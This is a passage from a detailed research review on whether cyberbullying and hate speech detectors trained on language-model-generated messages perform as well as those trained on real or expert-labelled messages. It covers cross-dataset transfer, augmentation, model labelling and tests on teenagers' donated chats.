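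The formula doesn't correct for the size of the in-domain training set. A small set gives a low in-domain score, which makes outside data look better by comparison. Annotators may also have labelled different things, and Van Hee and colleagues consider the definition of cyberbullying perhaps the most important reason why published scores vary so much. A recent review, *Language and context in cyberbullying research*, still finds datasets, labels and measures too inconsistent to compare studies directly.

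### From one bullying corpus to another

Emmery and colleagues also trained a detector on each of six English bullying corpora and tested it on all six. They used 90% of each corpus for training and the remaining 10% for testing. Each detector was a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives each word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights.

The detector trained on ASKfm transferred best. It also had by far the most training data, about 90,000 posts. The table gives Harm-F1, with trivial baselines calculated from each corpus's share of bullying:

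| Test corpus | Flag everything | Trained on the same corpus | Trained on ASKfm | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 8% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 123% |
| Formspring | 15% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 97% |
| YouTube | 22% | 36.5% | 42.1% | 138% |
| Twitter, keyword search | 11% | 50.8% | 13.9% | 8% |
| Myspace | 34% | 94.1% | 21.1% | below 0% |

On three corpora, the ASKfm posts were at least as useful as each corpus's own messages, probably because there were so many ASKfm posts. The YouTube corpus has only 3,438 messages in total.

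The way researchers built the corpora may explain both failures. They collected one of the Twitter corpora by searching for the words "bully" and "bullying", so many of its tweets are about bullying but aren't examples of it. In the Myspace corpus, each label applies to a batch of ten posts. A detector trained to find single hurtful messages is unlikely to do well on either corpus, whether humans or a language model wrote its training data.

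ASKfm was unusually good training data. Across all 30 pairings of a training corpus with a different test corpus, the median share of gain kept was only about 5%, and in 14 of them the detector scored lower than flagging every message would. Some of those 14 detectors may still have learned something, because a detector that flags few messages gets a low Harm-F1 even if most of its flags are correct. The test sets are also small, and the smallest contains only about 24 bullying tweets.

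By the same formula, the Llama detector kept 32% of the gain in the whole-conversation test, the Grok detector 18% and the GPT-4o detector 12%. All three kept more than detectors typically did when moved between Emmery and colleagues' human corpora, but less than in the best of those moves.

That comparison makes the synthetic data look better than it should, because the Dublin group used BERT. A word-based classifier depends on the same words appearing again, and only 254 of the 5,000 words and phrases with the largest weights occurred in all six test sets. BERT has learned general English, so it should handle unfamiliar wording better. The choice of measure also matters, since the Llama detector's share is 32% by Harm-F1 but 20% by accuracy.

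A detector can also transfer well without having learned much about bullying. One that Emmery and colleagues trained on toxic Wikipedia comments averaged 33% on the five corpora in the table, almost the same as the ASKfm detector's 34%. Much of what carries over between these corpora is probably open aggression, which both kinds of detector can recognise.

A large loss isn't inevitable, however. *AI-powered detection of cyberbullying in short-form video content* reports accuracies of 89.4% to 90.8% for a detector trained on one platform's videos and tested on another's. The correlation between its predictions and the correct labels was 0.78 to 0.80, where 0 means chance, so an uneven mix of classes can't explain the high accuracy. But this detector uses images as well as text, and a detector for a class group chat would often have no images to use.

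### Hate speech detectors lose accuracy too

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews studies that trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. Some older neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when trained and tested on different Twitter datasets. BERT did only slightly better, losing 2 to 30 points across four datasets.

Part of such a loss may come from an inflated starting score. Yin and Zubiaga describe a leading detector whose developers duplicated hateful posts before splitting the data into training and test sets, which inflated its F1. Emmery and colleagues found the same mistake in a bullying study, where every bullying message in the test set also appeared in the training set. Correcting this kind of error makes the transfer loss smaller only because it lowers the starting score to the detector's true performance.

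The human datasets also use different labels. Yin and Zubiaga list "racism", "misogynous", "toxic" and "overtly aggressive" among them. Even the same label can mean different things, and one study they review found that "hate speech" in the Davidson tweets was very different from "hate speech" in another widely used Twitter dataset. New vocabulary is also a problem. In another study, rare or unknown words occurred in 43% of the abusive tweets that detectors missed.

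Researchers disagree about which human datasets transfer best. Some attribute good transfer to a high share of abusive posts, while others found that two datasets with very little abuse transferred best, and attributed this to more explicit abuse and less biased sampling. A developer choosing a human dataset therefore faces much the same uncertainty as one choosing a generator.

Newer detectors still have uneven results. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, and Cardiff-RoBERTa on the four datasets they used for PersonaHate. The table adds how far each Harm-F1 is above the estimated score for flagging everything:

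| | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 63% | 61% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.3% | 79.9% | 75.8% | 55.5% |
| *points above* | 22 | 19 | 35 | 14 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7% | 71.7% | 90.8% | 68.8% |
| *points above* | 20 | 11 | 50 | 28 |

Llama Guard scores almost 30 points lower on MHS, which people wrote, than on HateBenchSet, which language models wrote. Zhang and colleagues cite this fall as evidence that detectors generalise poorly. Between two human datasets, HateXplain and MHS, the fall is 24 points. Most of that reflects a lower baseline, since flagging everything scores 61% on HateXplain and 41% on MHS. Llama Guard's lead over the baseline shrinks by only about 5 points, though this somewhat understates the loss because a detector has less room to improve on a higher baseline.

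Cardiff-RoBERTa's score fell from 90.8% on one human dataset to 68.8% on another. The two datasets have about the same baseline, so the share of hateful messages can't explain the fall. If the model had already trained on the Davidson tweets, as seems likely, a developer should expect a similar fall when such a detector is used on new data.

MHS allows a direct comparison of synthetic and human training data, with Casula and colleagues' 71.8% as the in-domain score:

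| Detector | Training data | Harm-F1 on MHS | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | human | 71.8% | 100% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | synthetic only | 70.9% | 97% |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | human | 68.8% | 90% |
| BERT | synthetic only | 67.8% | 87% |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | human | 66.7% | 83% |

On this test, moving from synthetic to human messages reduced performance no more than moving between human datasets did. If Casula and colleagues used a different cut-off for hate, the percentages would change but not the order of the detectors. The detectors also differ in their underlying models and amount of training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of who wrote the messages.

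Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, found an even smaller loss. They trained Gemma-2-9B, a language model far larger than BERT, to recognise threatening speech, using either human posts or a similar number of synthetic ones. Tested on human posts, the model had an F1 of 73.8% when trained on human data and 73.0% when trained on synthetic data.

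However, the synthetic posts had a considerable advantage because Calabrese and colleagues built them from phrases, including real hateful expressions, that annotators had marked in the human dataset the test posts came from. A developer without such a dataset couldn't do this. The model trained on human posts scored only 56.6% on synthetic ones, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately paired insults with targets that people rarely use them against.

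### What favours each side in the Dublin studies

The generators used the same stories and roles as the students, which favours the synthetic-only detectors. A bullying dataset from another platform would contain few messages about ballet or cigarettes at school, and most public posts don't come from a group chat with assigned supporters on both sides.

The authentic baseline has a different advantage because its training and test messages share translators, labelling rules and stories, even when whole conversations are held out. A detector trained on any other human corpus would lack this advantage too.

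The two advantages affect the measured gap in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Kazemi and colleagues could estimate the effect of the shared stories with the data they already have. They would train one detector on the students' conversations about three of the stories and another on an equal amount of Llama's conversations about the same three, then test both on the students' conversations about the fourth. If the Llama detector's score fell much further than the authentic one's, the shared stories were hiding part of the performance lost by training on synthetic messages.

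### The missing experiment

A proper control would train BERT on another human bullying corpus and test it on the same ten role-play conversations as the synthetic-only detectors. Yi and Zubiaga recommend that cyberbullying researchers test on more than one dataset, but here a second training corpus is just as important.

The English ASKfm posts would be a good choice, because the experts who labelled the role-play corpus followed guidelines written for ASKfm. The labelling rules would be nearly the same, so most of the difference would come from the platform, the period, the topics and the way people write. To match Llama's training set, researchers could draw 3,300 posts, about 1,270 of them bullying, and the corpus has more than enough of them. They should also train a detector on all the posts, since a developer with access to ASKfm would have no reason to use only a few thousand.

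Another difference is that people labelled the ASKfm posts, while GPT-4o labelled Llama's messages. To test how much this matters, the researchers could have GPT-4o label the selected ASKfm posts too, then train one detector on the human labels and another on GPT-4o's.

ASKfm consists mostly of questions and answers, so a poor result could come from that format rather than from the usual effect of changing datasets. A second human corpus closer to a group chat would help rule this out. The Dutch role-play has 4,889 messages and assigned roles, and Ollagnier's French role-play is similar, but both would need translation. *BullyBench*, which adolescents aged 15 and 16 helped develop, is another option, but its published tests concern participants' roles, so researchers might first have to decide which messages count as harmful.

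The Llama detector has a Harm-F1 of 53.4%, and the authentic detector has 68.2%. If detectors trained on other human datasets also scored around 53%, the Llama detector's gap would be the usual drop from moving to new data, and synthetic messages would be a reasonable substitute for human messages from another dataset. If they scored around 65%, most of the gap would come from the synthetic text, and a developer would do better to start with an old public dataset. If they scored below 50%, synthetic messages written to fit the children's situation would be more useful than messages real people wrote about something else.

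## Is it better to mix in real messages, or to have a language model label them?

For detecting bullying, a language model seems more useful for labelling messages than for writing them. On the role-play corpus, detectors trained on the students' messages with a model's labels came within 2 to 6 points of the accuracy achieved with the experts' labels. Mixing synthetic messages into the students' own made almost no difference. Generated messages have helped more with detecting hate speech, though the gain was smaller in a recent study than in an early one.

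### Adding synthetic messages to the students' own

In *SynBullying*, Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT on nine of the ten role-play conversations together with one generator's conversations, and tested it on the tenth. If they added every synthetic conversation, as they seem to have done, Llama's messages outnumbered the students' by 1.7 to 1 and GPT-4o's by 2.4 to 1. The last two columns are estimates from the two scores, calculated in the same way as for synthetic-only training:

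| Added to the students' messages | Harm-F1 | Accuracy | Harmful messages caught (of 664) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2% | 80.7% | 454 | 213 |
| Llama 3.3 | 68.7% | 81.2% | 452 | 200 |
| Grok-2 | 67.7% | 80.6% | 446 | 207 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 78.1% | 462 | 278 |

The gain from Llama's messages is about 13 fewer false alarms in 2,192 messages, which could easily be chance. Kazemi and colleagues don't report how much their runs varied, but in the earlier 439-message test the authentic detector's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With that much variation, two averages of ten runs each could differ by half a point by chance.

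Training on GPT-4o's messages made the detector somewhat worse. It caught about 8 more harmful messages but raised about 65 more false alarms, as would be expected if some of GPT-4o's mild messages had been wrongly labelled as bullying.

Kazemi and colleagues still recommend combining the two kinds of data, partly because it would help a detector recognise abuse written by language models, which bots can send. That is plausible, but they report results for mixed training only on the students' messages. Neither the April 2025 nor the August 2025 version of *Synthetic vs. Gold* tests mixing.

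The experiment also started with nearly 2,000 real messages, and adding more data of any kind to a set that large helps little. Synthetic messages would be more likely to help a developer who has only 100 or 200 real ones. Researchers could test this by adding Llama's 3,300 messages to small random samples of the students' messages.

### Having a language model label real messages

In the synthetic-labels set-up, Kazemi and colleagues removed the experts' labels from the students' training and validation messages, had each language model label the messages one at a time, and then trained BERT with the new labels. The next table compares the accuracy of three uses of each model on the same 439 test messages. BERT trained on the experts' labels scored 81.5%.

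| Language model | Used directly as the detector | BERT trained on its labels for the students' messages | BERT trained on its own messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 80.4% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |
| Grok-2 | 78.6% | 75.2% | 54.2% |

Accuracy falls from left to right for every model, even though the detectors in the last column were trained on twice as many messages. With Llama, accuracy drops a few points from each column to the next, while with Grok, most of the drop comes from having it write the messages.

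GPT-4o was the most accurate labeller, yet Llama's labels produced the more accurate detector. One possible reason is that Kazemi and colleagues left out the messages for which Llama gave no label, and those may have been the confusing ones. Another is the kind of mistakes each detector makes. Accuracy and macro-F1 together imply roughly these results on the 133 harmful and 306 harmless test messages:

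| Who labelled the training messages | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Harm-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 82 | 30 | 67% |
| Grok-2 | 92 | 68 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 | 31 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 24 | 55% |

Grok's labels were the worst by accuracy but slightly better than Llama's by Harm-F1. BERT caught more bullying when trained on Grok's labels than on the experts', but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. GPT-4o's labels made BERT less likely to flag messages. This is surprising because GPT-4o flagged too much when it labelled whole conversations for *SynBullying*, but there Kazemi and colleagues used a later version and showed it the context.

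The experts' labels mattered more as the training set grew:

| Real messages (training and validation) | Experts' labels | Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 351 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 877 | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| 1,402 | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| 1,753 | 81.5% | 79.1% |

With 351 messages, it made no difference who had labelled them, presumably because the detector's main problem was a lack of examples. With 1,753 messages, the detector scored 2.4 points lower with Llama's labels than with the experts'. Interpolating between the rows, I estimate that it would have scored the same with about 850 expert-labelled messages as it did with 1,753 labelled by Llama. On this corpus, a developer who can't pay annotators could therefore match their results by collecting about twice as many real messages and having Llama label them.

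### Using the language model as the detector

GPT-4o scored only 1.6 points higher than BERT on the 439 test messages, a difference of 7 messages. Kazemi and colleagues consider this small difference acceptable for a detector that can run on a phone.

The gap between GPT-4o and the BERT detector trained on authentic messages looks larger on the whole corpus. *SynBullying* reports results for both on all 2,192 messages but doesn't compare them. GPT-4o has a Harm-F1 of 75.0%, against BERT's 68.2%. It caught about 94 more harmful messages, a 14-point gain in recall, with only about 36 more false alarms. GPT-4o read the whole conversation, while BERT read each message alone, so part of the difference may come from context rather than model size.

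A language model used directly also needs no training messages, but it has to read everything a child sends and receives for as long as the child has the phone. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes a compromise in which a small model checks every post and passes only the difficult cases, such as sarcasm, to a large one. This would take considerably less computation. Some private messages would still have to leave the phone, and these would often be the most sensitive.

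### How many synthetic messages is a real one worth?

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, BERT had a macro-F1 of 67.7% after training on about 260 of the students' messages and 67.0% after training on about 2,600 of Llama's, so it took roughly ten synthetic messages to match one authentic message. Measured by accuracy, it took between five and seven, depending on the size of the training sets.

Khullar and colleagues' Hindi experiments suggest a similar ratio of about seven generated posts to one real post, but in Vietnamese no number of generated posts matched even 50 real ones.

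The ratio of ten applies only to Llama. Detectors trained on even the largest sets from GPT-4o and Grok scored so far below 67.7% that no ratio can be calculated for them. The ratio for Llama also probably overstates the value of authentic messages, because these seem to have come from the same conversations as the test messages.

The ratio can't be assumed to hold for larger amounts either. Llama's gains were already shrinking at 3,506 messages, so 17,530 might not match 1,753 authentic ones. The ratio also applies only to replacing authentic messages. When the mixing experiment added 3,300 Llama messages to authentic ones, accuracy rose by half a point, whereas the last 351 student messages in the earlier test had raised it by 1.1 points.

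### Larger gains for hate speech in 2021

The early results for hate speech were much more encouraging. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 for each of five human datasets, one on the hateful posts and the other on the harmless ones. They then used a BERT classifier to check the supposedly hateful output and discarded about two-thirds of it. They added as many as 240,000 of the remaining generated posts, half of them hateful, to the real training data.

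For comparison, they also tried adding the human-labelled posts from the other four datasets, usually about 80,000. The table shows Harm-F1 on held-out posts from the original dataset, averaged over the five datasets:

| Detector | Real posts only | With human posts from other datasets | With 240,000 generated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.9% | 77.6% | 79.4% |
| RoBERTa | 68.9% | 72.3% | 77.6% |
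| ALBERT | 80.3% | 79.6% | 82.6% |

In relative terms, the generated posts raised F1 by 3.1% to 13.2%, while human posts from other datasets changed it by −0.7% to 7.0%. Posts generated in the style of the target dataset were thus more useful than real posts from other datasets. But the generators could imitate that style only because they had learned from thousands of labelled examples.

Wullach and colleagues also tested detectors on each of the five datasets after training them on the other four. For all three detectors, the published baseline scores on the Davidson tweets are identical to those in the same-dataset test, which looks like a copying error. On the other four datasets, adding generated posts raised BERT's average Harm-F1 from 61.1% to 67.4%.

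Some of this improvement comes from flagging more posts. On tweets from the SemEval competition, 40% of which are hateful, BERT's recall rose from 43.7% to 93.1% and its precision fell from 66.8% to 51.0%. These figures imply that it went from flagging about 26% of the tweets to about 73%. Its resulting Harm-F1 of 65.9% is 9 points above what it would get by flagging every tweet.

The balance of the training data could explain this. Only 11% to 40% of the real posts were hateful, compared with half of the generated ones. A fair test of the generated text would compare it with a training set that repeats the real hateful posts until the two classes are closer in size.

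### Smaller gains in 2026

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, made that comparison. They kept half of the training data from each of four datasets and filled the gap in various ways. One of the datasets consists of adolescents' messages on the chat platform Discord, which makes it more relevant to child protection than most hate speech data. The table gives a selection of their F1 scores for toxic messages, in per cent:

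| What filled the gap | BERT, four datasets | RoBERTa, four datasets | BERT, Discord | RoBERTa, Discord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| Repeated real messages | 44.6 | 46.6 | 27.8 | 29.5 |
| Real messages translated to German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 29.4 |
| Mistral, without examples | 44.4 | 46.6 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Mistral, with five examples | 45.5 | 47.9 | 28.0 | 28.2 |
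| Llama 3.2 with ToxiCraft | 45.3 | 46.4 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o with ToxiCraft | 43.9 | 47.0 | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| The original real messages | 46.4 | 48.8 | 28.5 | 30.7 |

Even putting the original messages back added only 2.4 points, so any method's possible benefit was small. Repeating real messages added 0.6 points for BERT and 0.2 for RoBERTa, so a better balance between the classes explains little of the improvement here.

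ToxiCraft, the 2024 framework that has a language model write variations on a few real examples, hardly helped. With GPT-4o it changed the average by −0.1 and +0.6 points, and it lowered BERT's score on HateXplain from 34.6% to 29.3%. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models' messages too mild. But they were comparing ToxiCraft with their own method, and the version of Llama they used has only 1 billion parameters, so ToxiCraft may do better in other researchers' tests.

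In Li and colleagues' own method, a language model writes only harmless sentences. Small neural networks, one for each category of toxic message, write the abuse. Each begins by learning from real messages in its category and then alternates between two goals. Let *g* be a generated message, *x* a harmless sentence, Φ a function that turns text into a vector representing its meaning, and *D* the probability that a second network, the discriminator, gives to *g* being a real message of the right category. The generator lowers

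max over *x* of cos(Φ(*g*), Φ(*x*)) in one step, and 1 − *D*(*g*) in the next.

The first step moves the message away from the most similar harmless sentence, and the second keeps it close to what people write. This avoids refusals and softened abuse, because nobody asks the language model for anything offensive.

Among the generated and rewritten data, ToxiGAN's had the best average score, about equal to that of the original messages. But the differences between methods are often under a point, and each score is an average of only five runs. All the test messages came from the same datasets as the training messages, so the study can't show whether any of these methods helps on data from elsewhere. Detectors also remained poor on the Discord messages, whichever data was added.

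For BERT, rewriting messages by simply translating them to German and back worked as well as having Mistral write new ones from five examples. Rewriting can help more when the test data comes from a different source than the training data. In Casula and colleagues' study, paraphrased posts were much better training data than the originals for detecting abuse in a different set of tweets, but slightly worse for posts from the original collection. Rewriting requires real messages with labels, so it can't replace collecting them.

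### How little real data is enough?

Calabrese and colleagues replaced most of a human-written training set with synthetic posts to correct a bias in real hate speech, where certain insults nearly always appear with certain targets. A detector trained on real posts may recognise "are parasites" as dehumanising when the sentence is about immigrants, but not when it is about another group.

Calabrese and colleagues took phrases that annotators had marked in PLEAD, a dataset of human-written posts, and combined them so that each hateful phrase occurred equally often with each target. They used two language models to turn the combinations into 364,261 posts. They trained Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of real and synthetic posts, keeping the total number of posts the same.

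When the models learned to mark the relevant phrases and derive the label from them, replacing 75% of the real posts lowered micro-F1 (the share of posts labelled correctly) on real test posts by less than 2%. With 90% replaced, both models still scored above 70%, compared with over 75% for real posts alone. With all of them replaced, micro-F1 fell by nearly 30%, so keeping a small share of real posts prevented most of the loss. The near-equal results that Calabrese and colleagues obtained for recognising threats therefore didn't extend to the full task, in which the model also has to distinguish several kinds of hate speech.

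Models that labelled each post directly, as the Dublin detectors do, were less robust, losing 12% when synthetic posts made up three-quarters of the training data. All these models are about 70 to 80 times the size of BERT.

TARGET was meant to show the benefit of the synthetic posts, using eight tests with phrases or combinations missing from the synthetic training posts. Replacing 75% of the real posts with synthetic ones raised micro-F1 by 2.5 to 3.4 points, to between 49.0% and 50.3%. But the same two language models wrote TARGET, so some of the gain may come from the detector's familiarity with their style. An expert who checked 800 of the TARGET posts found the correct label on only 76%, so even a perfect detector would score well below 100%. TARGET tests how well a detector handles new combinations of phrases, which doesn't show how well it would handle posts by new people.

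### Pooling labels from several models

If one model's labels are nearly good enough, a majority vote among several models might be better. Horych and colleagues tried this in 2025 for media bias, or slanted wording in news. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* reports that three language models produced 48,330 labels this way. Classifiers trained only on these labels performed close to, or better than, classifiers trained on two expert-labelled datasets. They also scored 5% to 9% higher than the individual labelling models on a measure of correlation with the correct labels.

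On the role-play corpus, no BERT detector beat the model that had labelled its training data. Voting may explain the difference, since different models' mistakes partly cancel out, but Horych and colleagues also had 28 times as many labels. The media-bias results don't show that the approach transfers directly to abuse detection, although the survey considers that it does. A vote also can't correct an error that all the models share, such as mistaking an angry defence for an attack.

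Testing majority labels on bullying would take very little work. Kazemi and colleagues already have labels from Llama, GPT-4o and Grok for the same 1,753 messages, so they would only have to take the majority label for each message and retrain BERT.

### What each option requires

| Option | Real training messages | Human training labels | Use of the large model | Who or what reads private messages |
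|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic-only training | yes | yes | none | annotators |
| Augmentation | yes | yes | once, to write | annotators |
| Rewriting real messages | yes | yes | once, to rewrite | annotators and the model |
| Synthetic labels | yes | no | once, to label | the model |
| Language model as detector | no | no | for every message | the model, all the time |
| Synthetic-only training | no | no | once, to write and label | nobody |

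The last column covers only building the detector, except where the language model is the detector. Every option also requires people to read and label real messages for a test set.

A developer with real, labelled messages should train on them, and can try adding synthetic ones at little cost. If the messages have no labels, a language model can supply them. Families may be more willing to consent if a model, rather than a stranger, reads their children's chats. But labelling with GPT-4o would require sending the chats to another company, and families may object to that. Llama's weights are public, so a developer can run it on its own computers, and the detector trained on Llama's labels was also the most accurate of the three.

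When there are no real messages to train on, using a language model itself as the detector is the most accurate option, provided that the developer can pay for it and families accept that it reads everything. If the detector also has to run on the phone, the only option left is to train it on synthetic text.

This situation is rarer than it sounds, because developers still need real messages to test a detector. The Dublin group tested on 439 labelled real messages, and using 351 such messages for training and validation gave about the same macro-F1 as using 3,506 written by Llama. A developer with enough real messages to test a synthetic-only detector is therefore close to having enough to train a detector on real messages that performs about as well.

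## How far do the test results carry over to real conversations?

The scores from the role-play corpus probably overstate how well the detectors would work on a child's phone. Bullying is far rarer in ordinary chat than in the acted conversations, so most alerts would be false. No one seems to have used teenagers' real private messages to test a detector trained only on synthetic ones, so it is less clear whether the gap between detectors trained on synthetic data and those trained on authentic data would grow or shrink.

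### What acting changes

Researchers assigned the students their parts in the role-play, and the quarrel started with the exercise. A real bully may know which nickname a classmate hates or what happened at last year's party, and can use it in a message that looks harmless to outsiders. Students acting out an invented story have less of this history to use, so they probably rely more on open insults, which are easier to detect.

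The students probably also knew that adults would read what they wrote. *Creating a Multimodal Dataset of Images and Text to Study Abusive Language* (2020) describes later meetings in Italian schools that included the same kind of WhatsApp exercise. Two social scientists, two computational linguists and at least two teachers took part in each meeting. Some students may hold back in front of a teacher, while others may enjoy being allowed to swear.

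The role-play also has an unusual mix of roles, with the bullies' supporters writing 26% of the messages. *Enhancing the Identification of Cyberbullying through Participant Roles* (2020) reports that people helping the bully wrote only 24 of the 5,380 cyberbullying posts (0.4%) in the English ASKfm data. ASKfm's question-and-answer format gives bystanders less chance to join in than a group chat does, but the high share in the role-play also reflects how the researchers assigned the roles.

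Kazemi and colleagues' prompt to the generators describes teenagers who "are asked to role-play", so the models were imitating an exercise, and the synthetic conversations may resemble the students' acting more than real bullying. If so, the Llama detector would do worse on real conversations. The detector trained on the students' messages would probably do worse on them too. Emmery and colleagues' detector, trained on Dutch role-play, kept only 19% of the possible gain on real ASKfm posts, though the change of platform may explain part of that loss.

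### What translation changes

The students typed in Italian, but the detectors were tested on English translations. Translators had to decide how to handle misspellings, dialect and abbreviations. If they tidied these up, the English would look more like a language model's output, which would make the test easier for detectors trained on synthetic messages. But an Italian insult translated word for word may not sound like anything an English-speaking teenager or a language model would write, which would make the test harder.

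Translated messages are also a poor test of English slang. *Hateful Messages* (Fillies, Peikert and Paschke, 2023), a study of a Discord chat room, found that "kys" ("kill yourself") was among the five words most strongly associated with hateful messages. A detector could miss every such abbreviation and still do well on the role-play corpus.

Researchers could measure the effect of translation by having Llama write the conversations in Italian, training an Italian version of BERT on them, and testing it on the students' original messages. If it still scored about 15 points of Harm-F1 below a model trained on authentic messages, translation would not be the main reason for the gap.

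### Ten conversations are a small sample

The corpus has 2,192 messages, but messages in the same conversation share speakers, jokes and a story. A detector that misunderstands one running joke may get thirty messages wrong at once. Statisticians estimate how many independent messages such a sample is worth with the formula

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of messages, *m* is the average number per conversation, and *ρ* measures how alike the detector's errors are within a conversation (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). No one has published *ρ* for this corpus. If it were 0.05, the 2,192 messages would be worth only about 184 independent ones, and the margin of error for the Llama detector's accuracy would grow from 2 points either way to 6 or 7.

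The conversations also differ in length. According to Kazemi and colleagues, one has fewer than 10 messages, while the two about cigarettes average 287. If the researchers averaged their scores over conversations, the short one counted as much as each of the others.

The difference between the two detectors is more certain than either score, because both labelled the same conversations. If the authentic detector beat the Llama detector in all ten conversations, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since two equally good detectors would produce that result only about once in 1,000 tries. Kazemi and colleagues report only averages. Publishing the ten separate results would be an easy improvement, though it wouldn't show how the detectors handle a fifth story.

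### Real messages from young people

Testing on another role-play corpus would make the results depend less on these ten conversations, but the abuse would still be acted. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes the French corpus by Ollagnier and colleagues, which consists of 19 group chats from a role-playing game for high-school students. One expert labelled all the chats and a second reviewed four. Their agreement, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.98, is far higher than usual for labelling abuse. The guidelines may have been very clear, or the second annotator may have seen the first one's labels.

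The ASKfm posts are real and remain in order within their conversations, so researchers can use them to test whether context helps. But Van Hee and colleagues collected them in 2013 from public profiles where strangers could ask questions anonymously, which is a different setting from a class group chat in 2026.

The Discord data is more recent, from 2021 and 2022, and contains 88,395 messages, of which 6.4% are hateful. Fillies and colleagues chose the chat room partly because derogatory words were common in it, so this share doesn't show how common hate is in ordinary chat. One user wrote 38% of the messages and 44% of the hateful ones, so a detector's score would depend heavily on how well it classified that person's messages. The researchers present the data as youth language, but only 9 of the 32 users with a known age group were under 18, and nobody verified their ages.

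This seems to be the Discord data that Li, Fillies and Paschke used in *ToxiGAN*, where no detector scored above 31% for toxic messages. *ToxiGAN* appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing synthetic training data on young people's real chat. But its detectors had also trained on real messages from the same source, so the result doesn't show how well detectors trained only on synthetic messages would do.

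Private messages donated by young people are closer to what a child receives on a phone. *Unfiltered* (2025) describes one American collection of more than seven million Instagram messages from 195 accounts owned by people aged 13 to 21. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) uses another, with 2.4 million messages from 80 participants, to study mental health. About 14% of those messages were photos, video clips, reactions, calls or attachments, which a text detector can't read. Each donation also includes messages from many people besides the donor, and these made up 68% of the total.

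### A test on donated messages

Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, tested detectors on Instagram messages that 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18 had donated. Annotators read each message together with the ten before it. The test set had 7,525 messages, all from people other than the donors, and 40 of them were harassment, or about one in 190. The wider study had recruited many young people with suicidal crises or experience of cyberbullying, so harassment may be even rarer in other teenagers' messages.

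The researchers compared three detectors. In the first, Llama 4 read up to 50 earlier messages and then checked its own alerts. The second took a majority vote among 30 classifiers trained on public harassment datasets. The third was ToxicBERT, which Kazemi and colleagues had used to measure toxicity.

| Detector | Harassment caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 7,485) | Recall | Precision | Harm-F1 |
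|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, two steps | 24 | 109 | 60% | 18% | 28% |
| Vote of 30 classifiers | 16 | 82 | 40% | 16% | 23% |
| ToxicBERT | 13 | 135 | 33% | 9% | 14% |
| *None: flag everything* | 40 | 7,485 | 100% | 0.5% | 1% |

All three did far better than flagging everything, but at least four in five alerts were false. Llama 4's accuracy was 98.3%, below the 99.5% that a rule flagging nothing would score.

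Llama 4's lead is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues revised its instructions over dozens of rounds, based on how well it did on the same messages they used for the reported results. Only 40 of those messages were harassing, so a recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

The labels are also shaky. Two annotators gave the same label to 97.2% of the messages, but their kappa was only 0.11. These figures imply that both saw harassment in only about 30 of the 14,604 messages and that they disagreed on about 400. A third person settled the disagreements, so many of the final "harassment" labels probably depended on that person's judgement.

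The study offers some support for treating the role-play corpus as similar to real conversations. To make the suggested replies sound natural, Lu and colleagues set a range of 3 to 13 words, based on the middle half of the donors' own replies by length. The students' role-play messages average 8.3 words, well within that range, while messages from Llama 3.3 and Grok average about 16.

### How context changes the labels

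A detector that reads one message at a time can't tell friendly swearing from an attack. Stefano Menini and Sara Tonelli, who helped create the role-play corpus, measured how much this matters to human readers. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets twice, with and without the tweets that came before:

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Tweets | Abusive when read alone | Abusive when read in context |
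|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 18% | 10% |
| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14% | 6% |
| All | 8,018 | 18% | 10% |

Nearly half of the abusive labels disappeared when readers saw the tweets in context. Tweets in long threads looked milder even when read alone, but context also reduced their abusive labels by a larger proportion than in shorter threads. The correlation between swearing and the abusive label fell from 0.77 to 0.39, because readers could see when friends were joking.

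*Toxicity Detection* (2020) found a much smaller effect, with context changing only 5.2% of labels on Wikipedia discussion comments. Its annotators saw only the previous comment and the discussion title. Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) note in *Graphically Speaking* that most of the changes went the other way, from harmless to toxic. Wikipedia editors arguing about an article may also rely less on shared jokes than friends on Twitter do.

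### Whether detectors benefit from context

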